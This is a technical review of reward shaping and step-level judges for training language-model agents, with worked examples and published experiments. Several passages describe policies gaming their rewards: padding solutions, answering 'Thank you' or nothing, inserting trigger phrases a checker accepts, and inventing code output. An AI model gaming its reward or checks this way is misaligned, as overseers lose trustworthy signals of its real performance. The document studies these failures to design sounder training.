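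In the mug example, let Φ be 0 at the start and rise by 0.2 with each useful step, to 0.8 when the agent stands at the open cabinet with a hot mug. The first four steps earn 0.2 each. The last earns 1 for success minus 0.8, which is also 0.2, so the five steps earn 1.0 in total. The wandering agent gains 0.2 each time it reaches the microwave and loses 0.2 each time it leaves, so it ends with nothing. A badly wrong estimate also cancels out. If a judge rated standing next to the sofa at 0.9, the agent would gain 0.9 on arrival and lose it all later.

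That repayment depends on the potential being zero at every end point, including when the agent runs out of actions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for attempts of limited length. Suppose a developer instead gives a completed task a potential of 1, so that a success scores 2 in total, and lets failed attempts keep whatever potential they reached. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends at 0 averages 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. A policy that succeeds only 30% of the time but otherwise ends at the cabinet, with a potential of 0.8, averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.16, so training favors the worse policy.

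Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless the developer knows more about the environment. *HarnessMDP* (2026) applies both theorems to language-model agents. In its experiments, it sets the potential to zero everywhere and rewards only the final result. This is the safest choice, but it provides no step feedback.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score as the potential. They checked the theorem on a problem with three states and two actions, using four potentials, one of them deliberately misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the real rewards. The same policy was best with all four. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that the scores help an agent learn.

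Their full system also departs from the theorem. The language model scores progress towards the current subgoal, and the formula scores the situations before and after a step against the same subgoal, even when the step completes it. Suppose heating the mug raises the score for "heat the mug" to 1.0, and the next subgoal starts at 0.1. The next step subtracts only 0.1, so the other 0.9 is never subtracted and acts as a bonus for completing the subgoal. Since the system can also make a new plan partway through, a policy might earn this bonus more than once. Scoring the new situation against the new subgoal when a step completes the old one would restore the cancellation.

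### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly training finds it or what a policy looks like when training stops early. A good potential can save some rollouts, but a misleading one can waste many. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each situation, which is about as hard to know as the solution itself. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the extra rewards have the same effect as starting with different value estimates. On that view, the language model supplies initial estimates that experience later corrects.

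For some algorithms, this protection means the scores have no effect on learning. With γ = 1, the return from step t is the final reward minus Φ(s_t), and the action at step t doesn't affect Φ(s_t). If an algorithm compares the total rewards of whole attempts, the same constant appears in each total and cancels. The scores can affect learning only if the algorithm counts rewards over fewer steps or uses Φ as a baseline to reduce noise. The theorem also preserves whatever the outcome reward favours, so it can't help on tasks without a reliable outcome reward, where a judge would be most useful.

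It also does not cover scores for wording. If a judge adds 0.1 whenever the agent's reasoning sounds confident, the bonus rewards an action rather than a change in the situation, and nothing later subtracts it. Noise causes a smaller problem. A judge may score the same situation 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second, and the difference stays in the total unless the program stores the first score and reuses it.

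### Two remedies tested in mathematics

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs for their padded solutions. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and pays nothing for whatever is left above zero:

r_k = min(score_k − η, 0)

Good steps add nothing to the total reward and poor steps reduce it, so padding never increases it. With η = 0.2, the agent that finishes the mug task gets 1.0 and the wanderer gets −3.0. The drawback is that doing less becomes attractive. If a search takes five steps that the judge scores at 0, and half of such searches succeed, searching earns −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5 on average, whereas giving up immediately earns 0.

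The other repair, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. From the second step onwards, these rewards add up to 0.8, which is the second step's score, so padding the solution after that step doesn't increase the total.

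Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. In Ng and colleagues' formula, a step's return includes the estimate from before the action, which the action can't change, whereas in Delta it includes the score of the action itself. The PRM's scores can therefore still affect the policy, even when they are wrong, and the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply.

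Clipping alone brought accuracy to 30.3%, Delta alone to 30.7%, and the two together to 31.4%. All three are far above the 11.2% with raw step scores but close to the 30.6% from the final-answer reward alone. On this model, the remedies mostly undid the damage from the step scores. Standard normalisation of the scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. In separate tests on artificially padded solutions, some padded versions still scored higher than the correct original with either a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length.

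Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. Their argument is that a mathematical solution is only as good as its worst line, and that programs choosing among finished solutions already tend to rank them by their lowest step score. If step w has the lowest score in an attempt, the return is

G_t = score_w for steps up to and including w, and 0 for steps after it

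In practice, they multiply each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others. The weighted scores then add up to roughly the lowest score, so ordinary training code that sums scores still works. In the mug example, finishing earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and wandering earns 0, because repeating a useful step can't raise the lowest score.

A nine-step solution from training illustrates the difference between summing step scores and using their minimum. In it, three planning steps come before six working steps, some of which are wrong. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six working steps negative advantages. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving the problem. Using the minimum gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

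Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on human labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, summing the step scores made training collapse at step 25, even when the policy also received correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average across five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum form, Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3 for the PRM alone, 48.3 for correct-answer rewards alone, and 53.3 for the PRM plus correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. Runs with the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as runs without it to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

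The final scores are less impressive than they look. The PRM-only model's reported average is 49.3, but its five printed benchmark results average 48.3, level with correct-answer rewards. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% against 60% for both alternatives. Its average on the other four benchmarks is only about 0.6 points higher. However, it also beat the next best method on the other two models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

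The minimum form delayed exploitation but did not stop it. At step 270 the PRM's scores rose while correct answers fell sharply, as they did in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a line can't reflect the missing solution, and an answer with hardly any steps has few that could receive a low score. Correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on another model, training collapsed within five updates, after the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted.

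Both sets of experiments used mathematics. The minimum suits agent tasks less well, because an agent can often recover from a bad step. If opening an empty drawer gets the lowest score of an attempt, every good step after it gets no credit from the judge. A single false negative, a good step that the judge scores as bad, can also determine the score of the whole attempt.

### Comparing steps between attempts

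A widely used algorithm called GRPO gets its baseline by running several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average final reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, then gives the result to every step of the attempt. In iStar, Liu and colleagues add a second term. They standardise the step scores in the same way, across all the steps of all the attempts, and combine the two:

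A_t = A_outcome + α A_step

When the two mug attempts are treated as a group, the outcome term is +1 for the successful attempt and −1 for the wandering one. Of the 35 step scores, 20 are 0.2 and 15 are 0, which standardise to about +0.87 and −1.15. With α = 1, every step of the successful attempt gets +1.87, while the wandering attempt's useful-looking steps get −0.13 and its other steps get −2.15. Wandering is no longer rewarded, because a step's total does not include the scores of later steps. If α exceeds about 1.15, however, the wandering attempt's useful-looking steps get positive totals. If both attempts fail, the outcome term is zero and only the judge's scores change the policy.

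Liu and colleagues compared this with adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing any advantage. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded 76.6% of the time with outcome rewards alone, 81.3% with merged rewards, and 89.1% with separate terms. On the box-pushing puzzle, the success rates were 85.9%, 88.3% and 93.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the three methods rank in the same order on both tasks.

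The weakness of pooling every step is that it compares actions taken in very different situations. Under a value model, an agent at the cabinet with a hot mug gets a high score for almost anything it does. Comparing actions taken in the same situation would be fairer, so some methods look for steps in different attempts where the agent received exactly the same observation.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores steps in the same household game without using a language model as judge. It averages the returns of every visit to each observation, treats that average as a potential, and scores each action by how the potential changes. In three failed attempts to heat a mug and put it away, the agent reached a closed cabinet. It opened the cabinet in one attempt and left for a countertop in the other two. Comparing final results gave all three actions an advantage of −0.46. PGPO raised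 the advantage of opening the cabinet to +0.33, because attempts that had seen the open cabinet tended to do better, and lowered the advantage of each departure to about −1.1. Success in familiar rooms rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. However, PGPO standardises the changes within each group, so it loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping, as the paper acknowledges.

These comparisons depend on finding matches. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a step with a unique context gets no signal from them. In PGPO's training data only 3.2% of actions had no match, but *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports 30–36% for the same game, presumably because the two define a match differently. Liu and colleagues write that matching states are rare in open-ended language environments, such as their simulated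 social conversations.

Looser matching finds more steps to compare, but the steps are less alike. PGPO matches only the latest observation, so it can match two steps that both show "the cabinet is closed" even if the agent is holding a hot mug in one and a cold mug, or no mug, in the other. Each of its groups draws on eight attempts, yet 59% of actions belong to sets of 16 or more matching steps, so some attempts must have produced the same text more than once. Stock replies such as "Nothing happens" may explain some of this repetition. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats mismatched histories as a source of estimation error, and Zhang proves that when the text leaves out part of the true situation, it may be impossible to tell from the data even whether an action helped or hurt. Matching by similarity has the same problem,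 since "the cabinet is open" and "the cabinet is closed" differ by one word.

A language model can score a step that appears in only one attempt, because it has learned from other text what such a step usually leads to. The baseline then comes from the model's predictions instead of from other attempts, so any errors in those predictions carry over to the policy.

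## Which errors in the reward matter, in theory and in tests with planted errors

A language model's mistakes in judging steps carry over to the policy, but some do far more damage than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards for language models and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop learning or reverse it.

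### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge gives every step either 1 or 0. It wrongly accepts a bad step with probability p (the false-positive rate) and wrongly rejects a good step with probability n (the false-negative rate). A good step then earns 1 − n on average and a bad step earns p, so the gap between them is

J = (1 − n) − p = 1 − p − n

With p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, good steps earn 0.9 on average and bad steps earn 0.2. The gap, J, is 0.7, compared with 1.0 for a perfect judge, so learning is slower but still favours good steps. If J is 0, as with a judge that flips a coin or accepts everything, the scores carry no information about quality. If J is negative, training favours bad steps.

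Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in a group, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ. When half the answers are bad, this comes to 2.0 for a perfect checker and about 1.4 for the judge in the example. If b is the share of bad answers and η is the learning rate, b changes at the rate

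−η × (J/σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad answers become rarer or more common.

The team tested this on Python programming problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were:

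| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The second row uses the error rates from the worked example, and training kept a little over 70% of the gain from a perfect checker. The result in the last row is worse than expected for a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they are on the right track. This would push J down further.

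In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the formula can explain why. Early in training, most answers are wrong. A checker that accepts 70% of them gives out many rewards, so σ is large. A checker that accepts no wrong answers and only 30% of right ones gives out few, so σ is small. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is about 0.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Late in training, the theory predicts that false negatives do more harm, because the share of bad answers shrinks like 1/t² without them and only like 1/t with them. Rad and colleagues cite these late rates in support of their result, although the rates imply the opposite order.

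In theory, noise with a positive J changes only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point towards the reference policy. Random errors can then lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning, which matters for methods such as Choudhury's that use a KL penalty.

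Rad and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, so their result doesn't cover agents that take many steps. The same gap, J, applies to single steps when training compares actions taken in the same situation. But a positive J does not fix the problem with summed scores described earlier. With the example judge, a seven-step solution to the mug task earns 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 on average from its step scores. An agent that wastes 23 steps before the same solution earns another 23 × 0.2 = 4.6, for a total of 10.9, so even random false positives can reward wasted steps.

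### An error that the policy can repeat

Suppose the same judge also accepts one kind of bad step 95% of the time, such as announcing that the mug is hot without heating it. This step earns 0.95 on average, compared with 0.9 for a good step, so training favours it. The judge's mistake is an *exploitable error*, a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger repeatedly.

The judge's average error rate barely reflects the problem. Suppose the policy starts with 50% good steps, 49% ordinary bad steps and 1% false announcements. The overall false-positive rate is then 21.5%, and J is 0.685, almost the same as before. In each unit of time, an idealised form of training multiplies every option's probability by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the total to 100%. After 6 units, good steps make up 96% and false announcements less than 3%. After 78 units the two are equally common,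 and after 100 units false announcements make up 75%. By then nearly all bad steps are false announcements, which the judge usually accepts, so J has fallen to −0.05.

Training in this example appears to succeed for a long time because the gap between good steps and ordinary bad steps is fourteen times as large as the gap between false announcements and good steps. Measuring J on early rollouts would not have revealed the problem.

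### Tests with random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for some of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. With 40% of the problems reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which makes J equal to 0.

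The result does not hold for every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, another model that Lv and colleagues tested, collapsed when rewards were flipped for only 30% of questions. J was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in Qwen's successful run with 40% flipped. Lv and colleagues think Llama tolerated noise poorly because its reasoning ability was weaker, and note that it did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards.

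Qwen's tolerance is also less impressive than it appears from the two scores. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded common reasoning phrases. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. Accuracy peaked only about 5.6 points higher with correct rewards than with phrase rewards, and the run with 40% flips peaked 3.8 points below the run with correct rewards. By this measure, the flips removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers, although comparing the peaks of single runs gives only a rough estimate.

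Other experiments support this reading. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, because random rewards also improved Qwen and Llama models on certain logic tasks they already handled well, though not on tasks that suited them poorly.

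Wrong answer keys are a harder test than random flips, because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, a sign that they had learned the mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test by another team, in which the drop in scores, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

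It is unclear whether the distribution of flips matters. Lv and colleagues expected little harm from flipping individual answers instead of whole questions, since some correct answers in each group would still earn their reward. But in a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping 10% of individual verdicts caused a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best reward within 2 points of the clean run.

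### Tests with errors the policy could exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific errors in a checker for sums of long decimal numbers. The task is artificial, but the correct answer is always known, so they could track the policy's true accuracy alongside its reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which began at about 20% accuracy and reached roughly 90% when the checker was correct.

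False negatives mostly caused delays, even when they followed a pattern. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and then caught up. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic, but only because they had another way to express the right answer. If a checker rejects everything in some area, the policy gets no useful signal and learns nothing there.

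False positives did more lasting damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer pushed the policy toward more exact answers, and accuracy stopped rising.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, and the effect depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with a word typical of a polite opening, and 0.6% with a word associated with programming. With the polite word, the policy added the opening and otherwise kept reasoning properly. With the programming word, it learned a different way of working that led to wrong answers, in which it wrote program code and then made up the output because it had no way to run the code.

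Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage of the policy's answers that contain the trigger, calculated with correct rewards. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other answers. In further runs with a range of three-word phrases, common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases died out when it was negative but could still spread when it was positive, because the policy learned them together with correct behaviour.

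One comparison shows why an average error rate is a poor guide. The researchers took the checker that accepted near misses and restricted it to those above the right answer, or to those below it. The restricted checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range steadily pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

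They also tried switching to the correct checker from time to time. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Planting errors in language-model judges gives similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but did not learn to exploit the other two. A 60-step run without exploitation would therefore not have shown whether policies could learn to exploit any of the eight.

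Some patterned errors are hard to exploit. In a programming study with incomplete unit tests, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, the errors added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The policy had no easy way to produce more of the faulty programs that passed the tests, so the main harm was that the training reward overstated its progress.

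None of these experiments involved an agent acting over many steps. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how errors in checking agents' work affect training. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model and most use mathematics. An agent has many more places to find an exploitable error, since the judge scores every step, but it may take longer to find one that requires several actions in a row. It is not known how these two effects balance.

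### How accurate a judge has to be

*VerifyBench* (2025) introduces a test for judges that compare an answer with a known correct one. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the paper's training experiments on mathematics, judges with at most 81% accuracy on this test made the policy worse, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

If the test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. The theory of random errors predicts clear improvement at that level, and Rad and colleagues saw some improvement even when J was 0.3. So the judges' errors were probably not random, although unstable training could also explain the decline.

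The figures don't establish a general threshold, because they don't show what happens between 81% and 92%, and because judges differ in more than accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a far more accurate checker that improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, and a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than more accurate reward models did.

Lv and colleagues found a different pattern on open-ended questions, which have no reference answer. They trained reward models to 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy at identifying the more helpful reply. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate only 4% higher than the one trained with the 75% model, but 25% higher than the one trained with the 65% model. The reward models again differed in more than accuracy. The weakest model's scores clustered around 0.5, so they gave the policy little to learn from even when they were right.

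An agent's judge usually has no reference answer for a step, and it must score many steps per attempt. If it scored 92% of steps correctly, with independent errors, it would score all 14 steps of a typical household game correctly in only 31% of attempts. Under the theory of random errors, that is tolerable, but it may not be if most of the errors fall on one kind of step.

### False positives against false negatives

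Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that the two kinds of error have different effects in *best-of-N selection*, in which a program samples N answers from a fixed policy and returns one that the reward model accepts. Let g be the share of answers that are correct. If the reward model never rejects a correct answer, accuracy approaches a ceiling as N grows:

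g / (g + (1 − g) p)

If 10% of sampled answers are correct and the reward model accepts 20% of wrong answers, at most 36% of the answers it accepts will be correct, however many are sampled. False negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If the reward model rejects half of all correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, a 95% chance of finding an accepted correct answer takes 59 samples instead of 29.

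Rad and colleagues find no ceiling when J is positive because they study training, which selects repeatedly from an improving policy, whereas best-of-N selects only once. If the errors are random and p = 0.2, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by five, so accuracy would rise from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93%. The ceiling returns if the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, because repeated selection never makes that kind rarer relative to correct answers.

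The theorem assumes a yes-or-no score, fixed error rates and many independent samples. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or agents that act over many steps. For training, Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula in which training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies a step's probability by e^(score/β), before rescaling. With β = 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 148, and underrating a correct step by 0.5 divides its odds by the same factor. This formula alone therefore doesn't make false positives worse than false negatives.

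They have better evidence that PRMs err towards accepting steps. On a benchmark of mathematical steps, a widely used PRM accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected only 4% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.26. They attribute this partly to the training data. In Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. A model trained to label each step separately therefore sees far more correct steps than wrong ones.

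The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same earlier steps. It also uses later steps from the same solution as incorrect examples, since these may be true but come too early when moved forward. The false-positive rate fell from 69% to 47% and the false-negative rate rose from 4% to 13%, which raised J to about 0.40.

Agrawal and colleagues also used both PRMs to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. On grade-school word problems, accuracy was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM. PRISM was also ahead on two harder benchmarks, behind on two and level on one. But the original PRM is a weak comparison. Gupta and Joshi list a collapse from 71.11% to 31.16%, the same final score, for another paper led by Agrawal. If this is the same run, PRISM made the collapse less severe but did not prevent it.

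### Errors that do no harm or even help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless. One example is when an output's score is wrong but still below the policy's average reward at the start of training. Training will generally make such an output less likely anyway, so it makes little difference whether the judge gives it 0 or 0.1. The exception is an output that is actually the best one available.

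A wrong score is also harmless if the policy almost never produces the output that receives it. This guarantee is narrow because the highest allowed starting probability for that output shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the theorem, even one unit of training time with a 1% tolerance requires a starting probability below about one in a million. This is consistent with the earlier example, where false announcements began at 1% and eventually took over, and with the tests by Egashira and colleagues, where rare phrases spread.

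The surprising case is an error that speeds up learning. Suppose a policy fails completely in 60% of attempts at the mug task, heats the mug but never puts it away in 38%, and succeeds in 2%. The true rewards for these results are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.21. In the simplest version of the theory, the push towards each result is its probability times its advantage:

- heating the mug only: 0.38 × (0.5 − 0.21) = 0.110
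- full success: 0.02 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.016

Training pushes the policy towards the half-finished result seven times as strongly as towards full success, so the policy may spend a long time producing half-finished work. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the judge wrongly scores half-finished attempts as 0, the average score drops to 0.02, and training pushes the policy slightly away from them and towards full success only.

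This is a reason to be cautious about partial credit, such as vivo's reward for the share of sub-goals completed. Even a perfectly accurate progress score can hold back a policy that often gets halfway but seldom finishes. But a policy that never finishes learns nothing from a reward given only for success.

The proofs assume a single task, a simplified policy, an exactly calculated average update and a reward for the complete output, so they don't cover an agent that receives scores along the way. Shang and colleagues also used their categories to build accuracy measures for reward models that give more weight to errors that should harm training. These measures usually predicted a trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

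### Whether outcomes alone contain enough information

A developer weighing these risks might ask how much step scores help. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem covers decisions over many steps, but it assumes that the data include enough examples of the situations and actions that matter, and it applies to true rewards, not a judge's mistaken ones.

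The polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 30-step task could need 900 times as much data. The theorem also concerns how much information the data contain, and a common algorithm such as GRPO may not use all of it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie likewise suggest that any benefit of step feedback in experiments probably comes from the limitations of algorithms. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, which supports methods that estimate step scores from the outcomes of rollouts.

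The assumption about data is hard to meet early in training. A policy that completes the mug task once in 64 attempts has hardly any examples of the last few steps, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about what it can learn from them.

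## Training experiments that compare step scores with outcome rewards

In theory, step scores can speed up learning, but some errors in them can do lasting damage. Only training runs can show whether the benefit outweighs the damage for a real agent. A clean test would train two copies of the same policy on the same tasks with the same number of rollouts, one with outcome rewards only and the other with step scores as well. It would also repeat both runs several times. Published experiments rarely do all of this. Many compare a trained policy with its starting point, or with a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. A higher success rate then shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the gain came from the step scores.

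### Practising against a step scorer

Choudhury trained a small policy on ALFWorld, the household text game. Both the policy and the PRM were versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The policy first copied demonstrations and then went through three rounds of AgentPRM training. In unfamiliar rooms, with a limit of 30 actions, the results were:

| | Success | Games solved, out of 134 | Average actions | Success when choosing among 16 candidates |
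|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 87 | 14.9 | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 118 | 12.7 | 91.0% |

The total gain of 31 games is far too large to be due to chance. The gains from individual rounds are less certain. The first round added 12 games and the third only 3, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of 7 or 8 between equally good policies. Success on tasks that involve moving two objects rose from 35.3% to 64.7%, but these remained the hardest category.

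For the last column, the policy wrote 16 candidate responses at each turn, and a program carried out the one with the highest PRM score. After the first round, this raised success by 10.4 points without further training, almost as much as the second round did. The PRM's scores evidently contained useful information that the policy had not yet learned.

The table doesn't show whether the PRM was necessary. The PRM learned about success from rollout outcomes, and Choudhury could have trained the policy on those outcomes directly. He writes that outcome rewards are infeasible for tasks this long when access to the environment is limited, but he didn't test this. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later reported outcome-only training on the same game. It is also unclear how much data the first round took. Choudhury gives 10,000 rollouts per round when he describes the set-up, but 70,000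 when he compares the same 73.9% with another method.

Two further runs improved on the first round with the same starting policy and the same PRM. In one, half of the situations the policy practised in came from a stronger policy's attempts, and success peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% in the first round. In the other, Choudhury added a few lines to the prompt during practice, telling the policy to form a hypothesis about where the object might be and to explore different strategies. Success peaked at 84%, about 10 points above the first round. That gain was slightly larger than the first round's gain over the starting policy. When a study changes both the reward and the way the policy explores, it is therefore hard to tell how much each contributed.

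InversePRM, the method that learns its scores from demonstrations, started from the same policy. It reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for copying the same demonstrations. This is good evidence that practice with a learned scorer beats copying alone, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scorer and how much from the practice.

InversePRM's first-round result was also well above AgentPRM's 73.9%, which Choudhury takes as a sign that demonstrations make learning more efficient. That is plausible, although the demonstrations came from a larger and more successful 8-billion-parameter model. After the second round, the two methods' results differed by one game.

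### Adding step scores to outcome rewards

Liu and colleagues come closest to the clean test. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that fits an instruction, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The outcome-only runs used the same starting models and reinforcement learning settings, including eight attempts per task, as the runs with iStar's step scores. The main baseline was RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task. The success rates are averages over three random seeds:

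| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcome rewards, RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| Outcome rewards, GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| Outcome rewards, also comparing steps taken in matching situations (GiGPO) | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| Outcome rewards, RLOO, plus iStar's step scores | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

Most of the improvement came from outcome rewards. On WebShop, they raised success by 56 points, and step scores added another 9. On the puzzle, outcome rewards added 72 points and step scores added 5. But outcome training alone left 22.6% of shopping tasks and 13.7% of puzzles unsolved, and adding step scores removed about two fifths of those failures in each case. Both gains from step scores are large compared with the variation between seeds. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters gained a similar amount from step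 scores on WebShop, rising from 71.9% to 80.5% in a single run.

The comparison with GiGPO is less clear. GiGPO has no learned step scorer, yet on WebShop it came within 2.4 points of iStar, a smaller gap than the variation between its own seeds. On the puzzle, iStar did better than plain outcome training, but GiGPO did not. A developer whose agent often returns to the same screens may therefore get much of the benefit without a second language model.

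It is also unclear what the PRM's scores measured in the puzzle. The policy was a vision-language model that received the board as an image, but the PRM was a text-only model. If the PRM was given only the policy's written reasoning and moves, it was scoring the policy's description of the board and couldn't check that description against the board itself. Consistent, correct descriptions probably do go with solved puzzles, but a policy could learn to exploit the missing check in a longer run.

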